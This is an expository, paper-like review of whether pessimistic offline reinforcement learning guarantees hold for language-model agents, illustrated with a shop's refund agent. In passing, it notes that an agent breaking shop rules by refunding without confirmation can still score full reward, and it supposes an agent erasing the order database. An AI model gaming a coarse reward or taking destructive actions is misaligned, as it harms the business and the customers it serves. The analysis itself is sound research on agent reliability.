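# Do the Guarantees of Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning Hold for Deployed Language-Model Agents?

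## Pessimism, logged data and language-model agents

Offline reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a record of decisions others have made, without trying anything out itself. Hospitals, shops and recommender systems hold many such records, and experimenting on live patients or customers would often cost too much or do harm. But the record always has gaps. Some options appear in it thousands of times and others twice, and a program that doesn't account for the difference will often settle on one of the rare ones. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means ranking every option by a cautious estimate of its worth that drops as the evidence gets thinner. Theorists have proved that pessimistic algorithms do nearly as well as any way of acting that the record represents well.

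Those proofs concern carefully specified mathematical settings. Companies now use language models as agents that book flights, change databases and write code. These agents also have to act on limited evidence, so it would be useful if the proofs held for them too.

### A refund as a decision process

An online shop might let a software agent handle refunds. When a customer writes that a water bottle arrived cracked, the agent can look up the order, ask the customer a question, refund the money, refuse, or pass the case to a human clerk. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a similar test bed that simulates a retailer with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. They gave the agent seven tools that change the database, eight that do not, and a document of shop rules, and had a second language model play the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists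 the typical failures in this kind of work, including giving wrong information, breaking rules and failing to complete transactions.

Reinforcement learning treats such a situation as a Markov decision process. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the contents of the database, the conversation so far, and what is really in the parcel. An *action* is one of the agent's possible moves. After each action, the process moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and yields a numerical *reward*. In τ-bench, the only reward comes at the end. It is 1 if the database matches the single correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires, and 0 otherwise. This is a rough measure, as Yao and colleagues admit. An agent that breaks the shop's rules by paying out without asking the customer to confirm may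 still score 1.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (Customer service has its own use of the word. A shop's written refund rules are also a "policy", and an agent's policy in the technical sense may or may not obey them.) The *value* of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

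where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that arrive late. With one 0-or-1 reward at the end and no discounting, the value is simply the share of cases that the agent handles correctly. Single actions have values too. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average total reward when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. If paying at once for the cracked bottle leads to a correct outcome seven times in ten, its Q-value is 0.7. Given the exact Q-values of the best policy, a program could take the highest-valued action in every state and be done. The whole difficulty lies in estimating them.

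### Learning from the clerks' log

Suppose human clerks handled refunds before the shop deployed its agent, and the shop logged each situation, what the clerk did and how the case ended. The clerks' way of working is the *behavior policy*, the policy that produced the logged data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives nearly the same example, in which a business that wants software to take over from human operators can record the conversations those operators are already having. In the paper's definition of the offline problem, the algorithm receives a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and must produce the best policy it can without further contact with the environment.

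To do better than the clerks, the new policy must act differently from them in at least some states. Levine and colleagues see this as the source of the difficulty, because the algorithm has to estimate what would happen after actions that the log shows rarely or never. An unusual action also tends to lead to an unusual state, for which the log has even less data.

Errors can accumulate this way even when the advice in the log is perfect. Levine and colleagues cite a result about policies that imitate optimal advice but get a fraction ε of the logged situations wrong. Over a conversation of H steps, the best general bound on the number of mistakes grows like $H^2\varepsilon$. If the learner could also get advice on the situations it encounters while acting, the bound would grow like $H\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, a 1% error rate over 20 steps gives a bound of 4 mistakes without the extra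 advice and 0.2 with it.

A further problem arises even with a single state and a single decision. Suppose the clerks asked for a photograph of the damage in 400 cases, and 70% of those cases ended well. They also tried twenty other procedures, twice each, and each of these really works only 40% of the time. Each procedure has a 0.16 probability of succeeding both times, so the chance that at least one of the twenty shows a perfect record is about 97%. An algorithm that picks the highest average will almost certainly drop the photograph and adopt a procedure that fails more often than it works. More data on the photograph would not help, because the error comes from the estimates for the rarely tried procedures. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, meaning that the algorithm can choose a bad action "only because"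 the log contains so few examples of it.

Pessimism replaces the average with a *lower confidence bound*, a number that the true value exceeds with a stated high probability. For a success rate measured on n independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the observed rate minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ lies below the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 5%, the photograph scores 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64, and a procedure with two successes out of two scores 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, so pessimism selects the photograph. Requiring all twenty-one bounds to hold at once lowers both scores but does not change their order. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, conclude more generally that such an algorithm's shortfall against the option one hopes to match depends only on the uncertainty about that option, not on the worst error anywhere in the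 log.

Programs that can experiment instead add a bonus to uncertain options, because they learn about an option by trying it. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is this bonus with its sign flipped. An offline learner can't try options before it is deployed, so it counts uncertainty against them.

Pessimism in this sense differs from prudence because it penalizes actions with little support in the logged data, even if they are harmless. If the clerks never passed a case to a supervisor, handing a case over gets a poor lower bound, even if it is safe. A pessimistic algorithm will *abstain* (decline to act, whether by quitting, deferring to a person or asking a question) only if abstaining is one of its available actions and has a higher lower bound than all the others. Someone has to estimate that bound from data or set it by hand.

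### What the guarantees take for granted

The proofs rest on conditions that a shop could in principle check, at least roughly.

*Coverage* is how well the data represents the situations a given policy would encounter and the actions it would take. The clerks' log covers a policy of asking for photographs, with 400 cases, but not a policy of sending a courier to inspect the goods. Algorithms that rely on averages need good coverage of every policy they might choose. The main appeal of pessimistic algorithms is that they need coverage of only a single comparator policy, which is the policy their result is compared with in the guarantee.

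*Realizability* is the assumption that the class the learner searches contains the true function or model. If the learner considers only formulas based on price and delivery date, but success depends on the customer's past complaints, then no formula in the class is right, and a longer log does not change that.

The uncertainty must also be *valid*. Jin and colleagues require that, with a stated probability, the estimation error stay within the subtracted margin for all states and actions at once. If 300 of the 400 photograph cases came from one faulty shipment, a margin computed as though all 400 were independent is too small, and 0.64 may well be higher than the true value.

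Jin and colleagues also assume that the log comes from the same process in which the new policy will act. If a shop rewrites its returns rules in January, its December log comes from a different process.

The guarantees depend on these conditions in combination, and meeting one by a wide margin does not generally make up for missing another. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) lists nine sets of assumptions from the literature. For five of them, theorists have found tasks that no algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of data, including some in which the data covers every policy.

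The margin in a lower confidence bound is meant to capture *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Whether the courier procedure works is uncertain in this way, but whether a particular customer will be satisfied may stay uncertain even after a million cases. *Calibration* is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among the refunds to which a calibrated agent gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% are correct. An agent that answers "62%" every time, in a shop where 62% of refunds are correct, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which refunds to pay.

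### What a deployed language-model agent is

A developer building the refund agent today would start from a large language model rather than fit Q-values to the clerks' log. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. *Post-training* then adjusts it with worked examples, human preferences and rewards for completed tasks. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, distinguishes post-training on human preferences from post-training for agent work. The first treats each answer as a one-step decision process in which the model has all the relevant information. The second involves many steps and an environment that the model can only partly observe.

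The developer then writes a *prompt*, the standing instructions that the model reads first, and connects *tools*, functions that the model can call by writing their names and arguments. The short prompt in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, gives the model the role of a customer-service agent, includes the shop's rules, and allows either a message to the user or a tool call in each turn, but not both. Researchers usually count the whole message or call as one action, as *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The possible actions therefore include every text the model could write, and two refund calls that differ in one digit of the order number are different actions.

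Everything the agent does and receives goes into its *context*, the text on which it bases its next step. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) formalizes this as a state to which each transition appends the latest action and the new observations. By the tenth turn of a refund conversation, the agent is almost certainly in a state that no log contains word for word. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the environment into this record, which the agent can read in full, and the database, which it can inspect only through its tools. Much of the record comes from others, such as the customer's account of the cracked bottle, an error message from the payment system or a courier's tracking note. Any of this may be wrong, and the customer may be lying.

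This agent lacks some things that the theory assumes. It has a policy, since the model assigns a probability to every text it might write, but it usually has no explicit value function. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used training method, does not use a separate network to estimate values. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) explains that, on agent tasks, the method scores each whole trajectory (the full sequence of actions and observations) and assigns that score to every step in it. A careless refund and the sensible question before it therefore get equal credit. Some methods do estimate values. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), for example, trains a critic, a network that estimates value from the history so far. But a critic's output is still an estimate, and turning it into a lower bound requires a further argument about how wrong it might be.

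The agent usually has no labelled log of its deployment environment either. Its pretraining text does not record which refunds in this shop were correct. Developers can generate practice conversations with simulated customers, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. Logs do accumulate once agents are in service. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to predict from such logs how a new agent would perform. They have to treat the behavior policy as unknown, because the conversations may come from a mixture of models, prompts and versions. They judge that the pessimistic penalties developed in earlier work for low-dimensional control problems do not extend to observations in free-form text.

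### When a guarantee transfers

Suppose a deployed language-model agent chooses its actions by a pessimistic rule. Under what conditions can we prove that its value falls short of a comparator policy's by no more than a stated amount, and which parts of the proof still hold when a condition fails? "Transfer" can mean three things here.

A theorem may apply literally. Suppose the shop restricts its agent to five refund procedures, chooses among them using lower confidence bounds computed from the clerks' log, and keeps serving the same mix of customers under the same rules. The language model then only carries out the chosen procedure. If it does so just as the clerks did, the argument about the photograph applies unchanged.

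A theorem may apply *in a modified form*, with an assumption replaced or a conclusion weakened. For instance, one can treat the entire conversation as the state, and Jiang and Xie note that the standard analysis then applies. But coverage then concerns whole histories, so the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Or the theorem may serve only as an *analogy*. A developer who subtracts a penalty from the agent's self-reported confidence, or writes "when in doubt, do not refund" into the prompt, is using the idea of pessimism without meeting any of the conditions the proofs require. The agent may still behave better as a result, but the evidence for that would have to come from experiments.

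## How the pessimism guarantee is proved and what it assumes

### One decision

With a single decision to make, the proof takes two steps. Let $R(a)$ be the true average reward of option a, and let $R^-(a)$ be a lower bound on it computed from the log. Pessimism picks the option $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. Let c be the comparator option. If every lower bound is correct, so that $R^-(a)\le R(a)$ for all options, then

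$$R(c)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(c)-R^-(\hat a)\;\le\;R(c)-R^-(c).$$

The first step replaces the chosen option's true value with its lower bound, which is no larger, so the difference cannot shrink. The second step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound, so $R^-(\hat a)$ is at least $R^-(c)$. The loss is therefore at most the comparator's true value minus its lower bound, and this limit does not depend on the chosen option.

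If the comparator's interval extends $b(c)$ on either side of its observed average and contains the true value, that gap is at most $2b(c)$. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) treat this as folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and note that it holds for any problem of choosing from data, whatever its structure.

Suppose the refund shop scores every case from 0 to 1. Its clerks used procedure A 400 times, with an average score of 0.70. They used procedure B four times, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, which average 0.95. For both confidence intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, each may fail with probability 2.5%, and the two-sided Hoeffding half-width is $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.025)/(2n)}$. The half-width is 0.07 for A and 0.74 for B. The lower bounds are about 0.63 and 0.21, so the pessimistic choice is A, even though choosing the higher average would select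 B.

Pessimism may well be wrong here. If the true values equal the averages, the shop loses 0.25 per case by using A. The theorem allows this, since the permitted loss with B as the comparator is 0.95 − 0.21 = 0.74. That is a very weak guarantee, because the log contains so little information about B. With A as the comparator, the permitted loss is at most 0.15.

The intervals must all hold at once because the rule picks the option with the highest lower bound. If one of a thousand bounds is far too high, the rule will tend to pick that option.

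### Many decisions

In a refund conversation, the reward may arrive ten steps after the decision that earned it. *Pessimistic value iteration*, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, deals with this by working backwards from the last step. At each step h, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains, it subtracts a penalty from its estimate:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')-\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

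Here $\hat r_h$ is the reward estimated from the log, $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the cautious value already computed for $s'$, and $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty for uncertainty. The algorithm clips the result to the range of rewards still obtainable, takes the best action in each state, records its value as $\hat V_h$, and moves back one step. Because $\hat V_{h+1}$ includes the penalties from later steps, asking for a photograph scores lower if it tends to lead to a state the clerks rarely met.

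Whenever the penalty covers every estimation error, as validity requires it to do with a stated probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where H is the number of steps and the expectation runs over the states and actions that the comparator policy $\pi_c$ would meet. Jin and colleagues state this for the optimal policy, and Jiang and Xie for any comparator.

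The proof splits the loss into three sums. The first measures whether $\hat\pi$ takes the actions that its own estimates rank highest, which it does, so this sum adds nothing. The second collects the estimation errors along the path of $\hat\pi$. Lucky outcomes in the log could make the estimates too high and increase the loss, but after subtracting a valid penalty the estimates are never too high, so these errors cannot add to the loss. The third collects the errors along the comparator's path. Each is at most $2\Gamma_h$, because the estimate can be too low by up to $\Gamma_h$ and the penalty lowers it by another $\Gamma_h$.

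Small penalties add up over a long conversation. Suppose a conversation has ten steps and a single 0-or-1 reward at the end, and the comparator incurs a penalty of 0.02 at every step. The bound on the learned policy's shortfall is twice the total penalty, or 0.4. If the comparator resolves 90% of cases, the theorem guarantees only that the learned policy resolves at least 50%.

Someone still has to construct a valid penalty. Jin and colleagues do so for *linear* decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list $\phi(s,a)$ of d features:

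$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the logged cases, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that grows with $d$ and $H$. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the log. If pairs share features, a pair that never occurs can still get a small penalty, provided the log contains its features in other combinations. If the log covers the optimal policy well, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of logged conversations, so halving the loss takes four times as many conversations.

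Since the guarantee is a sum of penalties, a needlessly large penalty also weakens it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls Hoeffding-style penalties overly pessimistic because they assume the largest possible spread of outcomes everywhere. Bernstein-style penalties use the estimated variance instead. For a procedure that succeeds 98% of the time, the leading term of the Bernstein interval's width is a little over a quarter of the Hoeffding interval's width.

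### One lower bound for a whole policy

Pessimistic value iteration needs an interval for every state and action. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) instead compute a single lower bound on each policy's value at its starting state.

The method begins with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate Q-functions. For a policy π and a candidate f, the *Bellman operator* $\mathcal T^\pi$ gives the value that an action should have if f is right about everything that comes after it:

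$$(\mathcal T^{\pi}f)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma f(s',\pi)\big].$$

Here $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions $\pi$ takes in the next state $s'$. The true function $Q^\pi$ is the only function that satisfies $f=\mathcal T^\pi f$. Suppose $f$ assigns 0.9 to asking for a photograph, but an average of 0.6 to the situations that follow. With no immediate reward and no discounting, $f$ violates the equation, which requires these two values to be equal.

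The algorithm keeps every candidate whose contradictions, averaged over the log, are small enough to be due to chance. These candidates form the *version space*. Each one implies a value for π at the start, and the smallest of these values is the lower bound $J^-(\pi)$. If $\mathcal F$ contains $Q^\pi$, then with high probability $Q^\pi$ survives and $J^-(\pi)\le J(\pi)$. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest $J^-(\pi)$, and the one-step proof then applies with policies in place of options.

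Measuring the contradictions is harder than it looks. Each record contains only one next state, so the squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ mixes real inconsistency with luck. To remove the luck, the algorithm finds the function in $\mathcal F$ that best predicts $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ and subtracts its squared error. The best possible predictor is $\mathcal T^\pi f$, so $\mathcal F$ had better contain it. *Bellman completeness* is the assumption that it always does:

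$$\mathcal T^{\pi}f\in\mathcal F\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

Realizability requires only that $\mathcal F$ contain $Q^\pi$. In ordinary prediction, a developer who doubts realizability can switch to a larger class, but enlarging a class can break completeness. A class consisting of $Q^\pi$ alone is complete, because the Bellman operator maps $Q^\pi$ to itself. Adding a function whose image under the operator lies outside the enlarged class makes the class incomplete. Realizability alone is also not enough for the usual methods. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 example in which a standard iterative method diverges even with infinite data and a one-parameter class that contains the true function.

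Their survey gives the resulting guarantee as

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_c}\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of logged transitions, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 20 for γ = 0.95. $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of candidate value functions and candidate policies. These counts enter the bound only through a logarithm, so a million candidates contribute about 14. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

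The coverage coefficient $C_{\pi_c}$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the comparator visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the log. If a set of pairs makes up 10% of the comparator's steps but 0.2% of the log, $C_{\pi_c}$ is at least 50, and the same guarantee requires at least 50 times as much data as it would if the log matched the comparator's own mix of pairs. If the comparator visits a pair that never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Finer definitions of coverage can still give a useful bound in some of these cases when the value functions have structure, such as linearity.

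The theorem requires realizability for every policy in Π but completeness only for the comparator. Realizability keeps each policy's lower bound below its true value, and completeness keeps the comparator's bound from falling too far below. Other lower bounds avoid completeness by assuming a class that contains the coverage ratios. In the linear case with few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs less data than an earlier penalty-based method by a factor of order d, the feature dimension.

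### The conditions, and where the proof uses them

| Condition | Its role in the proof | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid lower bounds | Let the bound stand in for the chosen policy's true value | The rule favors the policy with the most inflated bound |
| Coverage of the comparator | Keeps the comparator's bound close to its true value | The theorem still holds but permits a large loss |
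| Realizability | Keeps the true value function among the candidates | The "lower bound" may exceed the true value |
| Bellman completeness | Separates inconsistency from luck | The comparator's bound may be far too low |
| Correct rewards | Tie the estimates to what the shop wants | The learner pursues the wrong goal |
| Unchanged environment | Lets averages from the log describe new cases | The bounds describe a process that no longer exists |

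Poor coverage is the mildest of these failures because it weakens the guarantee but leaves it true. An invalid bound is worse because the developer may see a reassuring number that no guarantee supports.

The proofs assume that each logged reward is correct. Sometimes the log has no rewards, and developers must infer them from the choices people made. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) finds that the penalty must then also cover the error in the inferred rewards. With this penalty, the loss still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

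Jin and colleagues allow the clerks to choose actions in any way, even adversarially or by a method that changes from week to week, but the reward and next state must depend only on the logged state and action. Suppose the clerks looked at photographs that the log doesn't store, and gave refunds only when the damage looked real. Refunds would then have an excellent record in the log, but an agent that refunded everyone would not match it. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this error.

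### What the theorem never promises

The guarantee is relative to the clerks' performance. If they handled every case badly, the learned policy may be nearly as bad and still satisfy the theorem. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that maximizes the worst-case *improvement* over a reference policy, which could be the clerks' own. This variant never does worse than the reference, as long as the true environment is among the candidates that fit the log. That gives a business a useful minimum, though one still set by how well the clerks performed.

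The guarantee also concerns expected return. Suppose the agent erases the order database in one case out of 10,000. With a reward of 0 or 1 per case, this lowers expected return about as much as one wrong refund in 10,000 cases. The shop could give the erasure a reward of −10,000, but that makes the range of rewards about 10,000 times wider. Under the bound above, the data needed for the same absolute loss then grows by a factor of about 100 million.

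Penalizing rare actions doesn't solve this, because the disaster may be a rare outcome of a common action. If procedure A has been used 400 times without a disaster, its disaster rate could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

### From the proofs to neural networks

Jiang and Xie acknowledge that little of this carries over to deep networks. Taken literally, maximizing $J^-(\pi)$ means going through every policy in Π. A more practical version alternates between finding the most pessimistic value function consistent with the log for the current policy and shifting the policy toward actions to which that function assigns high values. Finding that function is a nested minimization and maximization, which is hard to tune with neural networks. An existing implementation uses standard step-by-step value updates instead. In problems of fixed length, those updates settle the values of late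 steps before fitting the early ones, so pessimism about the starting state does not easily affect the later steps, and the guarantee is lost.

In pessimistic value iteration, a neural network can easily replace the linear regression, but nobody has a generally valid penalty $\Gamma_h$ for a network. A common heuristic uses the network's last layer as the feature list φ and applies the linear formula. According to the survey, this also breaks the guarantee.

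Both algorithms adjust the action probabilities in each state separately. A language model uses the same parameters in every state, so improving its policy in one state may make it worse in another, and one cannot tell from the log which states the comparator would visit. The survey lists efficient handling of policies with shared parameters as an open problem. The alternating algorithm also has to compute a normalizing sum over every possible action, and for a language model these actions are all the texts it could write.

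### Whether an offline learner needs pessimism

So far, pessimism has looked like the obvious choice for a learner that cannot experiment. Xiao and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They study one-step problems in which the log contains a fixed number of trials of each option, and compare rules that rank options by

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of option i and $n_i$ its number of trials. A negative α is pessimism, zero means going by the average, and a positive α is optimism. They measure *regret*, the shortfall from the best option. In the worst case, every possible rule has regret of at least the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ belongs to the least-tried option. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all come within a logarithmic factor of that limit, as long as α is not too large in either direction. Each rule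 has its own bad case. For pessimism it is a rarely tried option that is really the best, and for the others it is a rarely tried option that only looks good.

Worst-case regret therefore can't determine which rule is better. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which its regret is arbitrarily many times that of another rule that is also near-optimal in the worst case.

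Which rule does better depends on the log. Pessimism does well if the log contains many trials of at least one good option. Optimism needs many trials of every option worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. Pessimism's condition is usually easier to meet. Suppose the log contains very many trials of five options out of ten, picked at random, and one trial of each of the others. Pessimism then has a better regret bound than optimism in at least 99.6% of the possible selections. With two options, each rule does better half the time. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did better when the behavior policy often chose the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did better when it rarely chose the good ones.

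Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion that favors pessimism, which judges regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. Under this criterion, the pessimistic rule stays within a logarithmic factor of the ideal, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. In effect, pessimism suits logs that are informative about the best option.

Jiang and Xie caution that maximizing worst-case return and minimizing worst-case regret are different goals once pessimism is involved. The refund procedures show the difference. Given the intervals above, always using A risks a regret of up to 0.37, and always using B risks up to 0.56. Using A in a random 60% of cases and B in the rest lowers the worst expected regret to about 0.23. A shop that minds missed opportunities as much as bad outcomes would therefore have reason to mix the two, even though A has by far the better lower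 bound.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty in problems with many steps. Its Bayesian algorithm, Neubay, trains 100 models of the environment on the log, treats them as equally likely, and looks for the policy with the best average return across them. The policy takes the history so far as input, so it can adapt during use to whichever model seems to fit. In the paper's simplest example, the agent gets 100 tries at choosing between two options, but the log contains only one of them, which gives a reward half the time. A strongly pessimistic agent always chooses the known option, while the Bayesian agent tries the other one for a while and keeps whichever is better. The Bayesian agent therefore collects slightly less reward than the pessimistic one when the unknown option is worse, and much more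 when it is much better.

Ni and colleagues then tested Neubay on 33 logged datasets from simulated robots. The scores below are averages on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Neubay | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
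| D4RL AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Neubay trails on all four averages, though it set the best known mean score on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings separately for each dataset and reported the best results. This is common practice, but a learner with no access to the real environment couldn't tune this way.

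They also tested Neubay with a penalty put back in. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty made almost no difference, and the largest one cut the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. The score on one dataset rose from 54.2 to 105.8 with a penalty, while on the four AntMaze tasks where Neubay scored at all, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Even without a penalty, Neubay takes uncertainty into account by stopping an imagined trajectory when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. When this cutoff was lowered to the 90th percentile of the logged data, the D4RL locomotion average fell to 22.5 because the algorithm badly overestimated its returns.

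The results by type of data fit Xiao and colleagues' analysis fairly well. Neubay was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues attribute the weak results on narrow data to the difficulty of modeling an environment from so little variety. A log from trained clerks who all follow the same rulebook would probably be narrow in the same way.

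## What data coverage means when a pretrained model supplies the behavior

The coverage coefficient measures how well a log covers the behavior of a comparator policy. A developer who starts from a pretrained language model often has no log, only a model that already generates sensible ways to handle a cracked bottle. Whether pretraining has "covered" the task depends on what counts as the data.

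### Text, samples and outcomes

The *pretraining corpus* contains text about refunds, such as manuals, forum complaints and perhaps some transcripts. It shows what people write in these situations but seldom what happened as a result. *Samples from the base model* are the pretrained model's responses to a prompt. A developer can produce millions of them, and they show what the model tends to do. *Logged tool trajectories with outcomes* record the calls an agent made, the replies it received and how each case ended. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) represents such a record as a sequence of states and actions followed by a single total reward.

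The pessimism proofs require logged outcomes. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" to describe a model, and notes that offline reinforcement learning typically uses the word to describe a dataset. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both involve a ratio of probabilities.

Suppose two shops install the same base model with the same prompt, and in both shops the model gives a probability of 0.9 to calling the refund tool as soon as a customer reports a cracked bottle. In one shop, a bug in the payment system pays every refund twice, so the call is worth much less there. A lower confidence bound on the call's value, if calculated from that probability alone, cannot be both valid and useful in both shops. Four hundred logged refunds with their outcomes would be enough to distinguish the shops, but sampling the same call from the model another thousand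 times would not help, because the n in a confidence margin is the number of observed outcomes.

### How many samples it takes to find a good response

The model's probabilities do help us estimate how hard it is to find a good response by sampling. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. We assume for now that someone can score every response correctly.

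Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a model π by its *response coverage*,

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^\star_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal Y^\star_x$ is the set of optimal responses to prompt x. This is the average number of samples needed to get one optimal response, so lower is better. If a model answers half of all prompts optimally 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its response coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. Its overall success rate of 25.5% would suggest about four samples, which is far too few for the hard prompts. Best-of-N fails to return an optimal response with probability at most $\mathcal C_\pi/N$.

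Response coverage is an average, so a single possible prompt that the model can never answer makes it infinite. Chen and colleagues use a measure that tolerates such gaps. Their *coverage profile* of a model $\hat\pi$ with respect to a policy π is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the share of π's responses to which the model gives a probability at least N times too small. Here too, lower is better. Suppose the comparator policy asks for a photograph in 90% of cases and offers store credit in the other 10%, always in the same words. The base model asks for a photograph with probability 9% and offers credit with probability 0.01%. The ratios are 10 and 1,000, so the profile is 1 for N up to 10, 0.1 for N from there up to 1,000, and 0 beyond.

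Best-of-N works if the coverage profile is good. Chen and colleagues show that if $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, best-of-N with $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples achieves an average reward within $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$ of the comparator's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, 185 samples are enough to keep the shortfall to at most 0.11.

Coverage is also necessary in the worst case. For any N, there is a reward function on which best-of-N falls short of the comparator by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. The proof assigns a reward of 1 to the responses that the comparator gives at least 2N times as often as the model does, and 0 to all others. If only store credit is rewarded in the example, the comparator earns 0.1 per case and best-of-50 earns about 0.005. If the shop is just as happy with a request for a photograph, the same gap in coverage doesn't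 lower the reward.

### Why next-token training tends to produce coverage

Next-token training maximizes the total log-probability a model gives the training text. Suppose a candidate model gives 1% of the training responses a probability 1,000 times too small. Each of these responses lowers the model's total by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, relative to the true distribution. Higher probabilities on other responses can't make up the difference, because on a large sample no model's total exceeds the true distribution's by much. A model with many such gaps will therefore score lower than one without them. Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on the coverage profile that tightens as the training set grows, and whose main term also shrinks as N grows.

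Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining progress, is a poor guide to coverage. It reflects the average log-ratio between the true distribution and the model over a whole response, which generally grows with the length of the response. Under a best-of-N bound based on this average, D, getting within ε takes about $e^{D/\varepsilon}$ samples, or nearly 500 million when D = 2 and ε = 0.1. The bound based directly on coverage has no such explicit dependence on length.

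The direct bound has its own conditions: some model in the class must match the training distribution, prompts must come from the same distribution in training and in use, and the training text must cover the task. If the training distribution produces a correct response 10% of the time, the model's rate of coverage failure on the task can be up to ten times its rate over the training distribution. A refund procedure that exists only in one shop's internal handbook may not be covered at all.

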